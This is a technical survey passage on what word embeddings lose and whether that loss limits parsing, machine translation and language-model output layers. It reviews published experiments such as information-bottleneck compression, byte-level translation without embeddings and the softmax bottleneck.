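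Grammatical contexts matter most when vectors are very short. Köhn tested several kinds of embedding in seven languages by predicting seven properties from a word's vector alone, including its part of speech, its case and the part of speech of its head. This table gives the average accuracy with 200 dimensions and with 10:

| Vectors | 200 dimensions | 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | 80.7% | 57.8% |
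| CBOW | 80.4% | 64.2% |
| Grammatical contexts | 82.4% | 74.0% |

Köhn had no grammatical contexts for French, so the averages aren't perfectly comparable. But that is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the 16 points between skip-gram and grammatical contexts at 10 dimensions. A short vector keeps the strongest patterns in its table of counts, and the choice of contexts determines whether those patterns concern grammar or topic. A vector with 200 dimensions has room for both, and the difference nearly disappears. This also fits Melamud and colleagues' finding that their parser scored almost as well with 50 dimensions as with 200.

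Training vectors on grammatical contexts requires a parser, which is itself trained on a treebank, so these contexts can't replace the treebank. They extend what a parser has learned from a small treebank to words that occur only in a much larger text. Nearby words seem to matter most for grammar even when the vectors are trained without a parser. In *Learning to Embed Words in Context for Syntactic Tasks*, Tu, Gimpel and Livescu (2017) trained networks on tweets to compute a separate vector for each occurrence of a word. The vectors distinguished *4* the number from *4* meaning "for", and very small windows of surrounding words generally worked best for tagging and parsing.

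### Letters in place of word embeddings

A parser can work without word embeddings if it reads letters. *What's Going On in Neural Constituency Parsers?* (Gaddy, Stern and Klein, 2018) describes a constituency parser built around a recurrent network, which processes a sentence word by word in both directions and carries information from one word to the next. The parser uses the network's outputs at both ends of a stretch of words to score each phrase label the stretch might have. It then picks the tree with the highest total score.

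The standard version has two descriptions of each word. One is an ordinary embedding, trained along with the rest of the parser, and the other comes from a smaller recurrent network that reads the word's letters. Gaddy and colleagues removed or replaced these descriptions and measured F1 on the development part of the Penn Treebank:

| Description of each word | F1 |
|---|---|
| Embedding and letters | 92.22 |
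| Embedding only | 91.44 |
| Embedding and part-of-speech tag | 92.09 |
| Embedding, tag and letters | 92.24 |
| Letters only | 92.24 |

Removing the letters lowered the score by 0.78 points, and adding part-of-speech tags from a separate program recovered 0.65 of them. The parser with only embeddings therefore seems to have lacked information about each word's part of speech. The loss of identity probably contributed. All words missing from the training data shared one vector, as *Milky* did in the earlier example, so the parser couldn't use the *-ly* of an unfamiliar adverb.

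Gaddy and colleagues also tested whether the letter network had learned features such as suffixes and capital letters, which programmers had once written into parsers by hand. They trained a small classifier on the network's vectors for 80% of the treebank's vocabulary and used it to predict these features for the other 20%. It was at least 99.7% accurate on every feature.

The parser that used only letters scored within 0.02 points of the one that used both letters and word embeddings, a difference too small to be meaningful. The comparison slightly favours letters, because Gaddy and colleagues enlarged the letter network when they removed the embeddings. Still, the result shows that a parser doesn't need a stored vector for each word, at least when it can compute one from the spelling.

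### Reading a tree from frozen vectors

The parsers so far were all complex enough to compensate for poor vectors. In *Parsing as Pretraining*, Vilares, Strzyz and colleagues (2020) removed nearly all of that complexity, using a single layer that takes one word's vector at a time and predicts a label for that word. Together, the labels encode the whole tree.

Each label for a constituency tree has three parts. The first is the number of phrases the word shares with the next word, written as the change from the previous word's count. The second names the smallest phrase they share, and the third names any phrase that consists of the word alone. For example, the tree for *She saw it* has four phrases. *She* and *saw* share only the whole sentence, so the label for *She* is (1, sentence, noun phrase). *Saw* and *it* share the sentence and the verb phrase *saw it*, one more than before, so the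 label for *saw* is (+1, verb phrase, none). The label for *it* only has to record that the word forms a noun phrase. A program can rebuild the tree from these labels.

Vilares and colleagues compared static embeddings with contextual vectors from ELMo and BERT. They either froze the vectors or let training adjust them (for ELMo, training adjusted only how its layers were combined). They then repeated everything with a two-layer recurrent network between the vectors and the labels. The table gives F1 on the Penn Treebank:

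| Vectors | One layer, frozen | One layer, adjusted | Recurrent, frozen | Recurrent, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 32.9 | 42.8 | 80.7 | 88.0 |
| word2vec | 39.1 | 43.5 | 89.1 | 89.6 |
| GloVe | 37.9 | 42.9 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
| ELMo | 69.7 | 75.8 | 92.5 | 92.7 |
| BERT | 78.2 | 93.5 | 92.2 | 93.7 |

Static vectors scored badly with one layer, but they would have done so even if they had lost no information. A layer that receives only the vector of *it* must give *it* the same label in every sentence, although the right label depends on the neighbouring words. Random vectors, once adjusted, scored as well as GloVe, so about 43 is probably close to the best score that any static vector can achieve in this set-up.

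The recurrent network supplies the missing context, and it raised the score of frozen GloVe vectors from 37.9 to 89.2. Frozen random vectors, which contain no information except the identity of the words, scored 80.7. Adjusting them added 7.3 points, which left them 1.5 points behind GloVe. A parser can therefore learn most of what pretraining contributes by training on 40,000 labelled sentences.

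Pretraining helps more when the treebank is smaller. Vilares and colleagues also trained dependency parsers on the English Web Treebank, which has about 254,000 words, roughly a quarter of the number in the Penn Treebank's training sentences. The recurrent network had an LAS of 69.7% with adjusted random vectors, 72.5% with GloVe and 79.1% with BERT.

Frozen vectors from a version of structured skip-gram scored 89.0 with the recurrent network, no better than ordinary word2vec. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because these vectors had 100 dimensions and the others had 300. But a network that reads the words in order can learn about order from the treebank, so vectors that encode it help it less.

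BERT's frozen vectors gained 14 points from the recurrent network, so they already contained much of the information that the single layer had failed to extract. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020) report in *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks* that John Hewitt and Christopher Manning found a good part of the dependency tree in the distances between contextual vectors. They learned one linear transformation that makes the distance between two words' vectors match the number of links between them in the tree. Connecting the closest words then recovered 82.5% of the links with a large version of BERT and 77.0% with ELMo, ignoring link direction and punctuation.

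The errors in the single-layer tests show where context matters most. Static vectors did fairly well on short, common units such as noun phrases and on linking *the* to its noun, but much worse on long phrases, verb phrases, subjects, objects and the main verb of a sentence. Gaddy and colleagues found evidence that recurrent networks supply this kind of context. A small network given their parser's vector for a phrase could predict the label of the next larger phrase 92.3% of the time. Predictions based only on the phrase's own label could be right at most 43.3% of the time.

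BERT with a single layer still scored 2.3 points lower on the Penn Treebank than the leading parsers of 2018 and 2019, which scored 95.8. Those parsers also used BERT but added components designed for parsing. Since both kinds of system started from BERT, the gap comes from how they used its vectors rather than from information missing from the vectors.

### Forgetting on purpose

If a parser needs only part of the information in a word vector, the rest may interfere with parsing. In *Specializing Word Embeddings (for Parsing) by Information Bottleneck*, Li and Eisner (2019) trained a network to keep the information that helps with parsing and discard the rest. They started from ELMo's contextual vectors, which have 1,024 numbers per word.

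Write X for the ELMo vectors of a sentence, Y for its correct dependency tree and T for the compressed vectors that the parser receives. Training looks for the compression that minimises

−I(Y; T) + β · I(X; T) + γ · sum over words i of I(Tᵢ; X | X̂ᵢ)

The first term rewards compressed vectors that contain a lot of information about the tree. The second penalises them for containing any information about the original vectors, whether or not it is useful. A fact about a word is therefore worth keeping only if it helps the parser enough to outweigh the penalty, which is scaled by β. Discarding information brings no benefit when β = 0, while the best solution when β is very large is to discard all of it.

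Because ELMo's vectors are contextual, the vector for *bank* may also contain information about the next word. The third term is meant to prevent the compressed vector from keeping that instead of information about *bank*. It measures how much information the sentence gives about the compressed vector beyond what X̂ᵢ gives, where X̂ᵢ is ELMo's vector for word i before the network processes the context. The weight γ sets the penalty. Even without a penalty, this came to about 3.5 nats per word, compared with about 50 nats for the second term (a nat is 1.44 bits). The compressed vectors already contained mostly information about their own words, so the third term made little difference.

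### How noise removes information

Even a single number can identify a word, so Li and Eisner's method removes information by adding noise. For each word, a small network computes an average and a variance for each of 256 numbers, and the parser receives one random draw from the resulting normal distributions, even when it parses test sentences.

Suppose one of the numbers in a word's embedding averages +1 for plural nouns and −1 for singular nouns, and the two kinds are equally common. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, the sign of the number is wrong only about 3 times in 100,000. If the standard deviation is 2, the sign is wrong 31% of the time, and the parser can hardly rely on it.

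Computing the exact amount of information would require the overall distribution of compressed vectors, averaged over all possible sentences. Li and Eisner replace this with a simpler distribution r, which they adjust to fit as well as possible. The penalty for a word is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far its own distribution lies from r. This can only overestimate the true information, so pushing it down also limits the true amount. In the example, if r is a normal distribution with the right average and variance, the penalty for noise of standard deviation s is

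½ · ln(1 + 1/s²)

This comes to 1.42 nats for s = 0.25 and 0.11 nats for s = 2. The true information can't exceed 0.69 nats, because there are only two possibilities. Reducing the noise from 2 to 0.25 adds a penalty of 1.3β to the objective. Training will reduce the noise only if knowing whether the noun is plural raises the average log-probability of the correct tree by more than that. Making the averages larger instead of the noise smaller doesn't avoid the penalty, which depends only on the ratio between them.

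The first term of the objective is also too hard to compute exactly, so the method uses the parser's log-probability for the correct tree instead. The parser and the compression are trained together. The amount of noise can differ from word to word, which a fixed cut in dimensions doesn't allow. For an adjective, the parser may need little more than the part of speech, but for a preposition it may need the specific word.

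### Better parsing with less information

Li and Eisner tested the method on treebanks of nine languages, using only sentences of up to 30 words. They compared it with three alternatives. One parser received the original ELMo vectors. Another received vectors cut to 256 dimensions by principal component analysis (PCA), which works much like truncated SVD and keeps the directions that vary most. The third used the same network as the bottleneck method, trained with the parser, but without noise. The table gives the LAS in percent:

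| Language | Original | PCA | Trained, no noise | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 75.1 | 74.3 | 75.9 | 77.9 |
| Chinese | 70.9 | 69.7 | 73.4 | 75.4 |
| English | 82.4 | 82.3 | 83.9 | 85.1 |
| French | 78.4 | 74.9 | 81.6 | 82.8 |
| Hindi | 87.0 | 86.6 | 87.1 | 86.6 |
| Italian | 86.3 | 85.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| Portuguese | 81.3 | 80.8 | 82.1 | 83.6 |
| Russian | 78.3 | 77.7 | 80.0 | 81.4 |
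| Spanish | 80.8 | 80.2 | 83.5 | 83.7 |

The bottleneck scored higher than the original vectors in eight of the nine languages, although the difference in Italian was not significant. PCA lowered the score in all nine. It may discard distinctions that matter for grammar because they vary too little among ELMo vectors, like the distinction between *hot* and *cold* in the small table of associations.

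Noise accounts for less than half of the improvement. On average, the original vectors scored 80.1%, the trained network without noise 81.6% and the bottleneck 82.6%. Learning a compression that suited the parser added 1.5 points, and noise added 1 more. In Spanish and Italian, the noise made no significant difference.

By the data processing inequality, none of these compressed vectors can contain more information about the tree than the original ones do. Li and Eisner attribute the gain to less overfitting. With 1,024 numbers per word, a parser trained on a small treebank can learn accidental patterns that don't hold in new sentences, much as extra dimensions can add noise to word2vec. Overfitting may not explain all of the gain, though, because the smallest treebanks should then gain most. Chinese and Russian, which had the smallest, gained 4.5 and 3.1 points, but French gained 4.4 with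 one of the largest.

### How much of a word a parser needs

Moderate compression removed much of the information about which word a vector stood for. Li and Eisner trained a classifier to recover the stem of an English word, such as *play* from *player*, from its compressed vector. It was wrong less than 15% of the time after light compression and 66% after moderate compression. The same vectors still showed quite well whether a noun was plural, what tense a verb had and whether it took an object. Vectors of 5 numbers per word worked about as well as vectors of 256 when both held the same amount of information.

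However, the parser is less accurate when each word is reduced to a category. In another version of the experiment, the bottleneck method learned a set of 64 tags, and the parser received only one tag for each word. As β fell and the method could make finer distinctions, the tags first separated nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and later separated groups such as *his* and *their* from *him* and *them*. With these tags, the LAS was 74.2% in English, compared with 71.2% for the parts of speech assigned by linguists and 85.1% for the compressed vectors. In Chinese, the three scores were 59.1%, 51.0% and 75.4%.

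A parser therefore needs more than the part of speech but much less than the full identity of most words. But attachment scores may understate how much a word's identity matters, because a decision such as where to attach *in my pajamas* affects only one or two links. Li and Eisner also chose β separately for each language to get the best parser, so the vectors in their best English parser may have kept more information about each word than those in the stem test did.

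## Does the loss limit translation?

Word vectors do not seem to limit translation much when a system has plenty of training text. Translation systems work about equally well with short and long word vectors, and some work without an embedding table. Losing a word's identity does harm translation, because a system has to distinguish *llama* from *alpaca* to translate them correctly, even though a parser can treat them alike. The best-known information bottleneck in neural translation came from compressing a whole sentence into one vector, not from the word vectors.

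### A whole sentence in one vector

The neural translators of 2014 typically had two recurrent networks. The first, the encoder, read the source sentence one word at a time and updated a single vector after each word:

**h**ₜ = f(**h**ₜ₋₁, **e**ₜ)

Here **e**ₜ is the embedding of word t and f is a learned function. The second network, the decoder, produced the translation from only the last of these vectors. If that vector has 1,000 numbers, there are 100 numbers per word for a 10-word sentence but only 20 for a 50-word sentence. In 2014, Kyunghyun Cho and colleagues found that such a system translated short sentences fairly well, but that translation quality fell quickly as sentences grew longer or contained more unknown words.

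Dzmitry Bahdanau, Cho and Yoshua Bengio removed the bottleneck in work published in 2015. Their encoder kept a vector for every source word. Before writing the i-th output word, the decoder computed a new weighted average of them:

**c**ᵢ = sum over source words j of aᵢⱼ · **h**ⱼ

This was an early form of the attention that transformers use. The weights aᵢⱼ change with every output word, so the decoder can draw mostly on the source words it needs at that moment. The table gives BLEU scores for English to French:

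| Longest training sentence | One vector | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| 30 words | 13.93 | 21.50 |
| 50 words | 17.82 | 26.75 |

The attention system trained on the longer sentences showed no decline on test sentences of 50 words or more. Both kinds of system used word embeddings, so the loss that attention repaired must have been in the sentence vector, not the word vectors.

The same experiment suggests how much losing a word's identity harms translation. The neural systems had a vocabulary of 30,000 words in each language and replaced all others with a single marker. The better attention system scored 34.16 on test sentences without unknown words, compared with 26.75 on the full test set. Those sentences may also have been easier, but an older phrase-based system without this vocabulary limit gained only 2.3 points on them. Unknown words therefore probably lowered the neural system's score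 by about 5 points, far more than any change to the size of word vectors did in the experiments below.

### Longer vectors and better starting values

If short word vectors lose information that a translator needs, longer ones should help. In 2017, Denny Britz and colleagues at Google tested this by training an English-to-German system with five sizes of embedding:

| Numbers per token | BLEU |
|---|---|
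| 128 | 21.50 |
| 256 | 21.73 |
| 512 | 21.78 |
| 1,024 | 21.36 |
| 2,048 | 21.86 |

Using 16 times as many numbers in each word vector raised the translation score by about a third of a point, and scores from repeated runs of the same system sometimes varied by almost as much. The system learned the vectors while learning to translate, so even the shortest ones could specialise in information useful for translation.

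The values in the vectors matter much more when there is very little training data. Ye Qi and colleagues showed this in 2018 by translating talks into English, with and without source-word vectors trained beforehand on a large text. For Galician, which had about 10,000 training sentences, pretrained vectors raised BLEU from 2.2 to 13.2. For Portuguese, which had about five times as many sentences, BLEU rose from 26.2 to 30.3. The vectors helped much less for Azerbaijani, raising BLEU from 1.3 to 2.0. Qi and colleagues concluded that pretrained vectors help most when training data is scarce but still sufficient to train a translator.

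Raunak, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *On Dimensional Linguistic Properties of the Word Embedding Space*, then removed information from such vectors. They used a popular method for improving scores on word-similarity tests, which subtracts the average vector and erases the directions in which the vectors vary most. They applied it to pretrained fastText vectors, used the results as starting values for a translator's encoder, and measured BLEU for three languages into English:

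| Directions erased | Azerbaijani | Belarusian | Galician |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.24 | 6.09 | 15.91 |
| 1 | 3.19 | 6.02 | 14.81 |
| 2 | 3.07 | 5.50 | 13.88 |
| 3 | 3.04 | 5.26 | 13.27 |
| 4 | 2.92 | 4.75 | 13.24 |

Removing each additional direction lowered the score in all three languages. The drops in Azerbaijani are too small to mean much alone, but in Galician, removing four directions lowered the score by a sixth. A change that makes vectors better for ranking similar words can therefore make them worse for translation.

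Raunak and colleagues think the translator lacked grammatical information, because the strongest directions contain some. They didn't test this in the translator. Their other experiments show that grammatical information isn't concentrated in the strong directions. When they averaged the word vectors of a sentence and predicted the depth of its syntax tree, the 100 strongest fastText directions gave 50.7% accuracy and the 100 weakest gave 56.8%. Discarding weak directions, as truncated SVD does, may therefore also remove information that a translator could use.

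### Translating without an embedding table

Shaham and Levy (2020), in *Neural Machine Translation without Embeddings*, removed the embedding table. Their translator reads and writes bytes. A byte has 256 possible values and the vectors inside the network have 512 numbers, so a one-hot vector for each byte fits. The vector for the letter *R*, for example, has its 1 in position 82.

An ordinary transformer uses the embedding table **E** at both ends. Write **X** for the one-hot vectors of a text, **P** for vectors that mark each token's position, and **Y** for the network's final vectors. The two designs then differ as follows:

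| | With embeddings | Without embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Input | **XE** + **P** | **X** + **P** |
| Output | softmax(**YE**ᵀ) | softmax(**Y**) |

Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities. Without **E**, the number in position 82 of the final vector is the score for *R*. The design adds three trainable numbers: one scales the encoder's one-hot vectors, one scales the decoder's, and one scales the output scores. All three start at √512, or about 22.6. The size of an input vector can affect how well a network learns from it, as in Bochkov's experiments with fixed codes.

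Shaham and Levy trained the system on TED talks in English and ten other languages, including Chinese, Arabic, Russian and Turkish, with 100,000 to 215,000 sentence pairs for each language. They compared it with ordinary transformers that read word pieces, characters or bytes. The table shows BLEU scores averaged over the ten languages. The last two rows come from a second round of experiments with a different training method, token dropout.

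| Direction | Word pieces | Characters | Bytes, learned embeddings | Bytes, one-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From English | 20.96 | 20.88 | 20.76 | 21.27 |
| Into English | 27.05 | 26.06 | 25.79 | 26.30 |
| From English, token dropout | 21.26 | 21.44 | 21.22 | 21.27 |
| Into English, token dropout | 27.57 | 26.77 | 26.67 | 26.20 |

In the first round, one-hot bytes beat learned byte embeddings in 19 of 20 cases and tied in the other, Russian to English. Their average advantage was about 0.5 BLEU. One-hot bytes did at least as well as word pieces in eight of the ten languages when translating from English. Word pieces did better when translating into English, except from Turkish, where the two did equally well.

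Shaham and Levy's translator improved when one-hot vectors replaced its trainable embeddings, and they traced most of the advantage to dropout. Dropout is a standard training method that sets random numbers in a vector to zero so that the network doesn't depend too much on any one of them. If dropout erases a fifth of the numbers in a dense embedding, the network can still identify the token from the rest. A one-hot vector has only one nonzero number, so erasing it deletes the token. The one-hot system was therefore trained to translate with some of its earlier output missing.

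Deleting tokens during training probably helps because the decoder then receives the correct beginning of each translation, whereas in use it receives its own earlier output, which may contain mistakes. Shaham and Levy suspect that the deletions prepare it for an unreliable beginning.

To make the comparison fair, the researchers trained every system with token dropout, which deletes whole tokens from the decoder's input. This improved every system except the one-hot one, whose scores hardly changed between the two rounds apart from a fall from 12.2 to 11.2 on Japanese to English. One-hot bytes and learned byte embeddings then scored almost the same when translating from English. Into English, one-hot bytes were worse by an average of almost half a point, about 0.1 of which came from the fall in the Japanese score. Learned byte embeddings therefore bring a small benefit, and only for translation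 into English.

The one-hot network also has something close to an embedding table in its first layer. The attention mechanism there multiplies the input by separate matrices to compute queries, keys and values. As in the table lookup, multiplying a one-hot vector by a matrix picks out one row, but here the row is scaled and combined with information about the token's position. Each layer has four copies of this mechanism, so every byte has 3 × 4 = 12 learned vectors in the encoder and another 12 in the decoder. Shaham and Levy point out that these differ from ordinary embeddings because no single vector represents a byte throughout the network. But the experiment doesn't show that a translator can work without learning any vectors for its tokens.

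The byte-level result also doesn't show much about what a word's embedding loses. A table of byte embeddings contains little distributional information to begin with, because the letter *b* adds no shared meaning to *bank* and *bread*. The result shows that a translator can build its own descriptions of words from symbols that only identify letters. This takes more computation, because an average Russian sentence in the data has 170 bytes but only 26 word pieces.

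### Bytes in several languages

*Local Byte Fusion for Neural Machine Translation* (Sreedhar, Wan and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison with a single system that translated seven languages into English. The average BLEU was 18.5 with one-hot bytes, 18.6 with learned byte embeddings and 19.2 with word pieces. Adding a component that combines runs of one to four neighbouring bytes raised the scores to 19.4 with one-hot bytes and 19.9 with learned embeddings. Combining neighbouring bytes therefore helped more than giving each byte a learned vector.

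Word pieces kept a clear lead only in Lao, which had the least training data, at 2,700 sentences. They scored 9.2, while the simple byte systems scored less than 6. A byte system has to learn how bytes form Lao characters and words, but a word-piece vocabulary provides some of those units from the start.

In another experiment, bytes did much better because the word-piece system lost the identity of many tokens. Sreedhar and colleagues trained translators on one language and tested them on a related one that they had never seen. The third column gives the share of test tokens that were missing from the word-piece vocabulary, and the others give BLEU into English:

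| Trained on | Tested on | Unknown tokens | Word pieces | Bytes, learned | Bytes, one-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | Azerbaijani | 41.5% | 3.7 | 6.9 | 5.7 |
| Russian | Belarusian | 48.1% | 1.7 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Portuguese | Galician | 23.7% | 7.6 | 15.2 | 16.4 |
| Czech | Slovak | 30.0% | 2.9 | 11.4 | 11.9 |

Longer vectors wouldn't reduce this loss, because all unknown tokens share one marker. But the loss may not explain the whole gap, since a word-piece vocabulary made for Czech may also split Slovak words in unhelpful places.

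### Predicting a vector instead of a word

An ordinary translator gives every word in its vocabulary a score. Tokarchuk and Niculae (2023), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Random Target Embeddings for Continuous-Output Neural Machine Translation*, trained translators that output a vector instead. The program then picks the token whose own vector points in the most similar direction. If **h** is the network's output and **E**(t) is the vector of the correct token, training minimises

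1 − cos(**E**(t), **h**)

The target vectors have to stay fixed. If training could move them, it could reduce the error to zero by making them all identical, and the program would then be unable to choose a token.

One might expect such a system to need vectors that place related words close together, so that a near miss produces a synonym. Tokarchuk and Niculae tested this by comparing random directions with pretrained vectors, which they took from an ordinary translator trained on the same data. They used three language pairs, with 207,000 training sentences for English to Turkish, 612,000 for Romanian to English and 9.1 million for English to German. These are the BLEU scores:

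| System | English–Turkish | Romanian–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary translator | 12.3 | 31.7 | 33.1 |
| Pretrained target vectors | 10.4 | 29.0 | 29.2 |
| Random target vectors | 8.9 | 28.8 | 31.8 |
| Mixture of the two | 10.4 | 29.5 | 32.0 |

Random vectors did worse with the smallest set of training sentences, about equally well with the middle one and better with the largest. A translator with enough examples can apparently learn which vector to produce even if the vectors don't show which words are related.

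However, the 2.6-point lead for English to German overstates the benefit of random vectors. The systems in the table used beam search, which keeps several partial translations open and chooses among them at the end, and this harmed the system with pretrained vectors. When that system took the best token at each step instead, it scored 31.3, only half a point below random vectors.

Random vectors helped most with rare tokens, on which they did better than even the ordinary translator. In the pretrained table, most rare tokens had almost the same direction as their nearest neighbour, which was usually another rare token, so a tiny error in the output vector could select the wrong token. With random vectors, the cosine between a token and its nearest neighbour was around 0.4 for both rare and common tokens, so the output vector could be less accurate and still select the right one.

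This is a loss of usable identity information. The pretrained vectors of two rare tokens may differ slightly, and an exact search could distinguish them, but the network can't produce a vector accurately enough to use the difference. The mixture in the last row of the table supports this explanation. Tokarchuk and Niculae gave the pretrained vectors a weight of 0.9 and the random ones 0.1, which kept most of the original similarities but moved rare tokens apart. The random part contains no information about language, yet adding it raised the score for Romanian and German and left it unchanged for Turkish.

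All these systems scored lower than the ordinary translator, so the experiment doesn't show that random vectors would improve the usual design. An ordinary output layer learns its vectors together with the rest of the network and can keep them apart, although there may still be words it can never rank first.

### Ambiguous words

Translation exposes mistakes about word senses, because different senses often need different words. The German *Schlange*, for example, can mean a snake or a queue. In 2017, Annette Rios Gonzales and two colleagues built a test with 7,200 such cases for German to English and 6,700 for German to French. A system passed a case if it gave the correct translation a higher probability than a copy in which the ambiguous word was translated in the wrong sense. A neural translator of the time passed about 70% of cases and did especially poorly on rare senses.

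Adding vectors for separate senses improved the results on rare senses. But a program used the context to choose each sense vector, so the translator also received the result of that analysis. The improvement therefore doesn't establish that the single word vector had lost the rare senses, though its bias towards common senses suggests that it had.

Later work suggests that translation systems work out an ambiguous word's sense in the network above the embedding table. In 2019, Gongbo Tang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a system had translated an ambiguous noun correctly. The classifier did significantly better with the encoder's contextual vectors than with the word embeddings. The encoder had therefore added information from the sentence that the classifier couldn't find in the word's embedding.

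Commercial systems still had difficulty choosing the right sense of an ambiguous word for some years. In 2022, Niccolò Campolungo and colleagues used their benchmark, DiBiMT, to test translations of ambiguous English words into five languages and found that systems favoured common senses. In 2023, Vivek Iyer and colleagues found that large language models could match or beat DeepL and Meta's NLLB translator on ambiguous sentences in four of five languages when the models were shown suitable examples or trained further on ambiguous sentences.

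GPT-5.5 scored 95.6% on Philippov and colleagues' dictionary test, which suggests that context is now enough to determine most word senses in English. But the test doesn't measure translation. A translator can mistake one sense for another without affecting the result if both have the same translation, or understand a word correctly and still choose a poor equivalent.

### How good translation is now

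The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs the main public comparison of translation systems. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 60 systems on new texts, many of them selected for difficulty. For 15 language pairs, professional annotators marked errors in the translations. Human translations were in the top group in only six of these pairs. The best system overall, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, beat the other models in 14 of them.

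By 2026, machine translations had become harder to distinguish from those of skilled human translators. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that machine translations now surpass the human reference in accuracy. It also reports that system rankings varied with how translations were judged, so higher accuracy doesn't settle which translation is best. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranked the 2026 entries with an automatic judge. Human post-editing came first, with an average rank of 1.3, while human translation from scratch averaged 13.3. The judge may prefer polished text, so the ranking alone doesn't show that most machines translate better than people.

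Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026) tested current systems on 20 language pairs from the 2026 conference. The table gives two scores out of 100, both from language models that compared each translation with a reference. All but the last two systems reasoned before answering.

| System | TransRubric | GEMBA |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.6 | 83.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 89.5 | 81.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.2 | 81.3 |
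| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.1 | 79.2 |
| Hy-MT3, 30 billion parameters | 85.6 | 81.1 |
| Microsoft Translator | 66.5 | 67.0 |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is also one of the two judges behind the TransRubric score, which may have helped it. Its lead is smaller on GEMBA, which used a different judge. The differences among the top systems are less certain than their large lead over Microsoft Translator.

These judges have largely replaced BLEU, but BLEU scores from older experiments still provide some evidence. *Hy-MT3* reproduces a comparison of automatic scores with human judgements at the 2026 conference. A version of BLEU that counts word pieces reached an agreement score of 0.885 for whole systems, compared with 0.920 for TransRubric. On individual passages, the figures were 0.566 and 0.744. BLEU is therefore much better at comparing systems over a whole test than at deciding which of two translations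 of a passage is better.

### The errors that remain

Many of the remaining errors have causes that richer word vectors wouldn't remove. In the 2025 findings, Kocmi and colleagues list problems with non-standard input, complex language, specialist terms, and gender. The English *The doctor arrived* doesn't reveal whether the doctor is a man or a woman, but many languages require a choice. If the rest of the text doesn't indicate the doctor's gender, no vector for the word *doctor* can supply it. Speech was the hardest kind of text to translate, probably because systems often worked from automatic transcripts that already contained mistakes.

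Translation errors are still common in everyday use. Tencent analysed 5,000 real translation requests and found at least one accuracy problem in 56.0% of the outputs of its previous model, Hy-MT2, and omissions or additions in 21.2%. According to *Hy-MT3*, the new model reduced mistranslations by 43% and omissions or additions by 74%. That leaves omissions or additions in between 5% and 6% of outputs and, if the mistranslations are the same errors as the accuracy problems, mistranslations in about 32%. An automatic judge identified the errors, and the totals include minor ones and don't separate wrong word senses from other mistranslations.

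The improvement in less common languages was even larger. Tencent extended the model's coverage from 38 languages to 102 and tested both versions on 64 additional languages. The score for translation to and from Chinese rose from 63.9 to 91.5 with the same number of parameters, so a shortage of parameters can't have caused most of the earlier errors. The new training probably mattered most, though the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any single change.

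Cohere, another developer of language models, saw a similar effect. In *North Small Translate*, Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) describe a translation model that handled tone, formality and idioms poorly in early human tests. They added training examples of formal and informal language in eight languages, along with translations of idiomatic sentences. The model's automatic score on the 2025 test texts rose from 71.3% after the first of five training stages to 81.8% after the last. They don't report how much the formality and idiom examples contributed, but they used the same underlying network at every stage, so the score rose without wider word vectors.

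## Does the output layer set a limit of its own?

Yes, but the limit rarely stops a model from picking the right next token. A narrow output layer makes some combinations of probabilities impossible, and it appears to slow training. Later layers can largely make up for a narrow input table, as in Bochkov's models with fixed input codes, but only a fixed formula follows the output layer.

### From a vector back to a token

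By the end of its last layer, a language model has turned the text so far into a hidden vector **h** of D numbers. The output layer holds a vector **w**(x), also of D numbers, for each token x in the vocabulary. The dot product of the two vectors is the token's score, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(x) = exp(**h**·**w**(x)) / sum over all tokens y of exp(**h**·**w**(y))

Some models reuse the rows of the input table as output vectors. With or without this reuse, there are far more tokens than dimensions. Llama 3.1 405B computes about 128,000 scores from 16,384 numbers, so it can't set each score independently.

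An output layer can prevent a token from ever being the single most likely prediction, as a toy model with three tokens and one hidden dimension shows. Let the output weights be −1, 0 and 1, so that a hidden value h gives scores of −h, 0 and h. The last token scores highest when h is positive, and the first when h is negative. All three tie at h = 0, so the middle token never scores highest on its own and its probability never exceeds one third, however much the rest of the network improves.

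A second dimension solves the problem. The three output vectors can then sit at equal distances around a circle of radius 1. If the hidden vector is 4 times any one of them, that vector's token scores 4 and the other two score −2 each, which gives the first token a probability of 99.5%.

### The softmax bottleneck

The general limit comes from Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*. Stack the hidden vectors for many different texts into a matrix **H**, and the output vectors of all the tokens into a matrix **W**. The table of all scores is **HW**ᵀ, which has rank at most D, just as word2vec's table of products does. To get log-probabilities, the softmax subtracts one number from every score in a row:

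log P(x | c) = **h**(c)·**w**(x) − z(c)

Here c is the text so far and z(c) is the logarithm of the sum in the softmax formula. Since z(c) is the same for every token, subtracting it adds at most one new direction to the table, a row of 1s. The model's log-probabilities therefore have rank at most D + 1, a limit called the softmax bottleneck. If the true log-probabilities of the language have a higher rank, the model must get the probabilities wrong for at least one text, even if the rest of the network is perfect.

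In the one-dimensional example, the scores −h, 0 and h are evenly spaced, so the log-probabilities are too. It follows that

P(middle)² = P(first) · P(last)

The model can produce probabilities of about 57%, 29% and 14%, but never 10%, 80% and 10%, or 45%, 10% and 45%.

Whether this matters for real text depends on the rank of the true log-probabilities, which nobody can measure directly. Yang and colleagues argue that the rank is high because small changes in context alter what comes next. For example, *Korea* often follows *north* in news about international politics, but rarely in a textbook on US domestic history. If the rank were only a few hundred, every such dependence could be built from a few hundred basic patterns, and Yang and colleagues know of nothing in linguistics that corresponds to these patterns.

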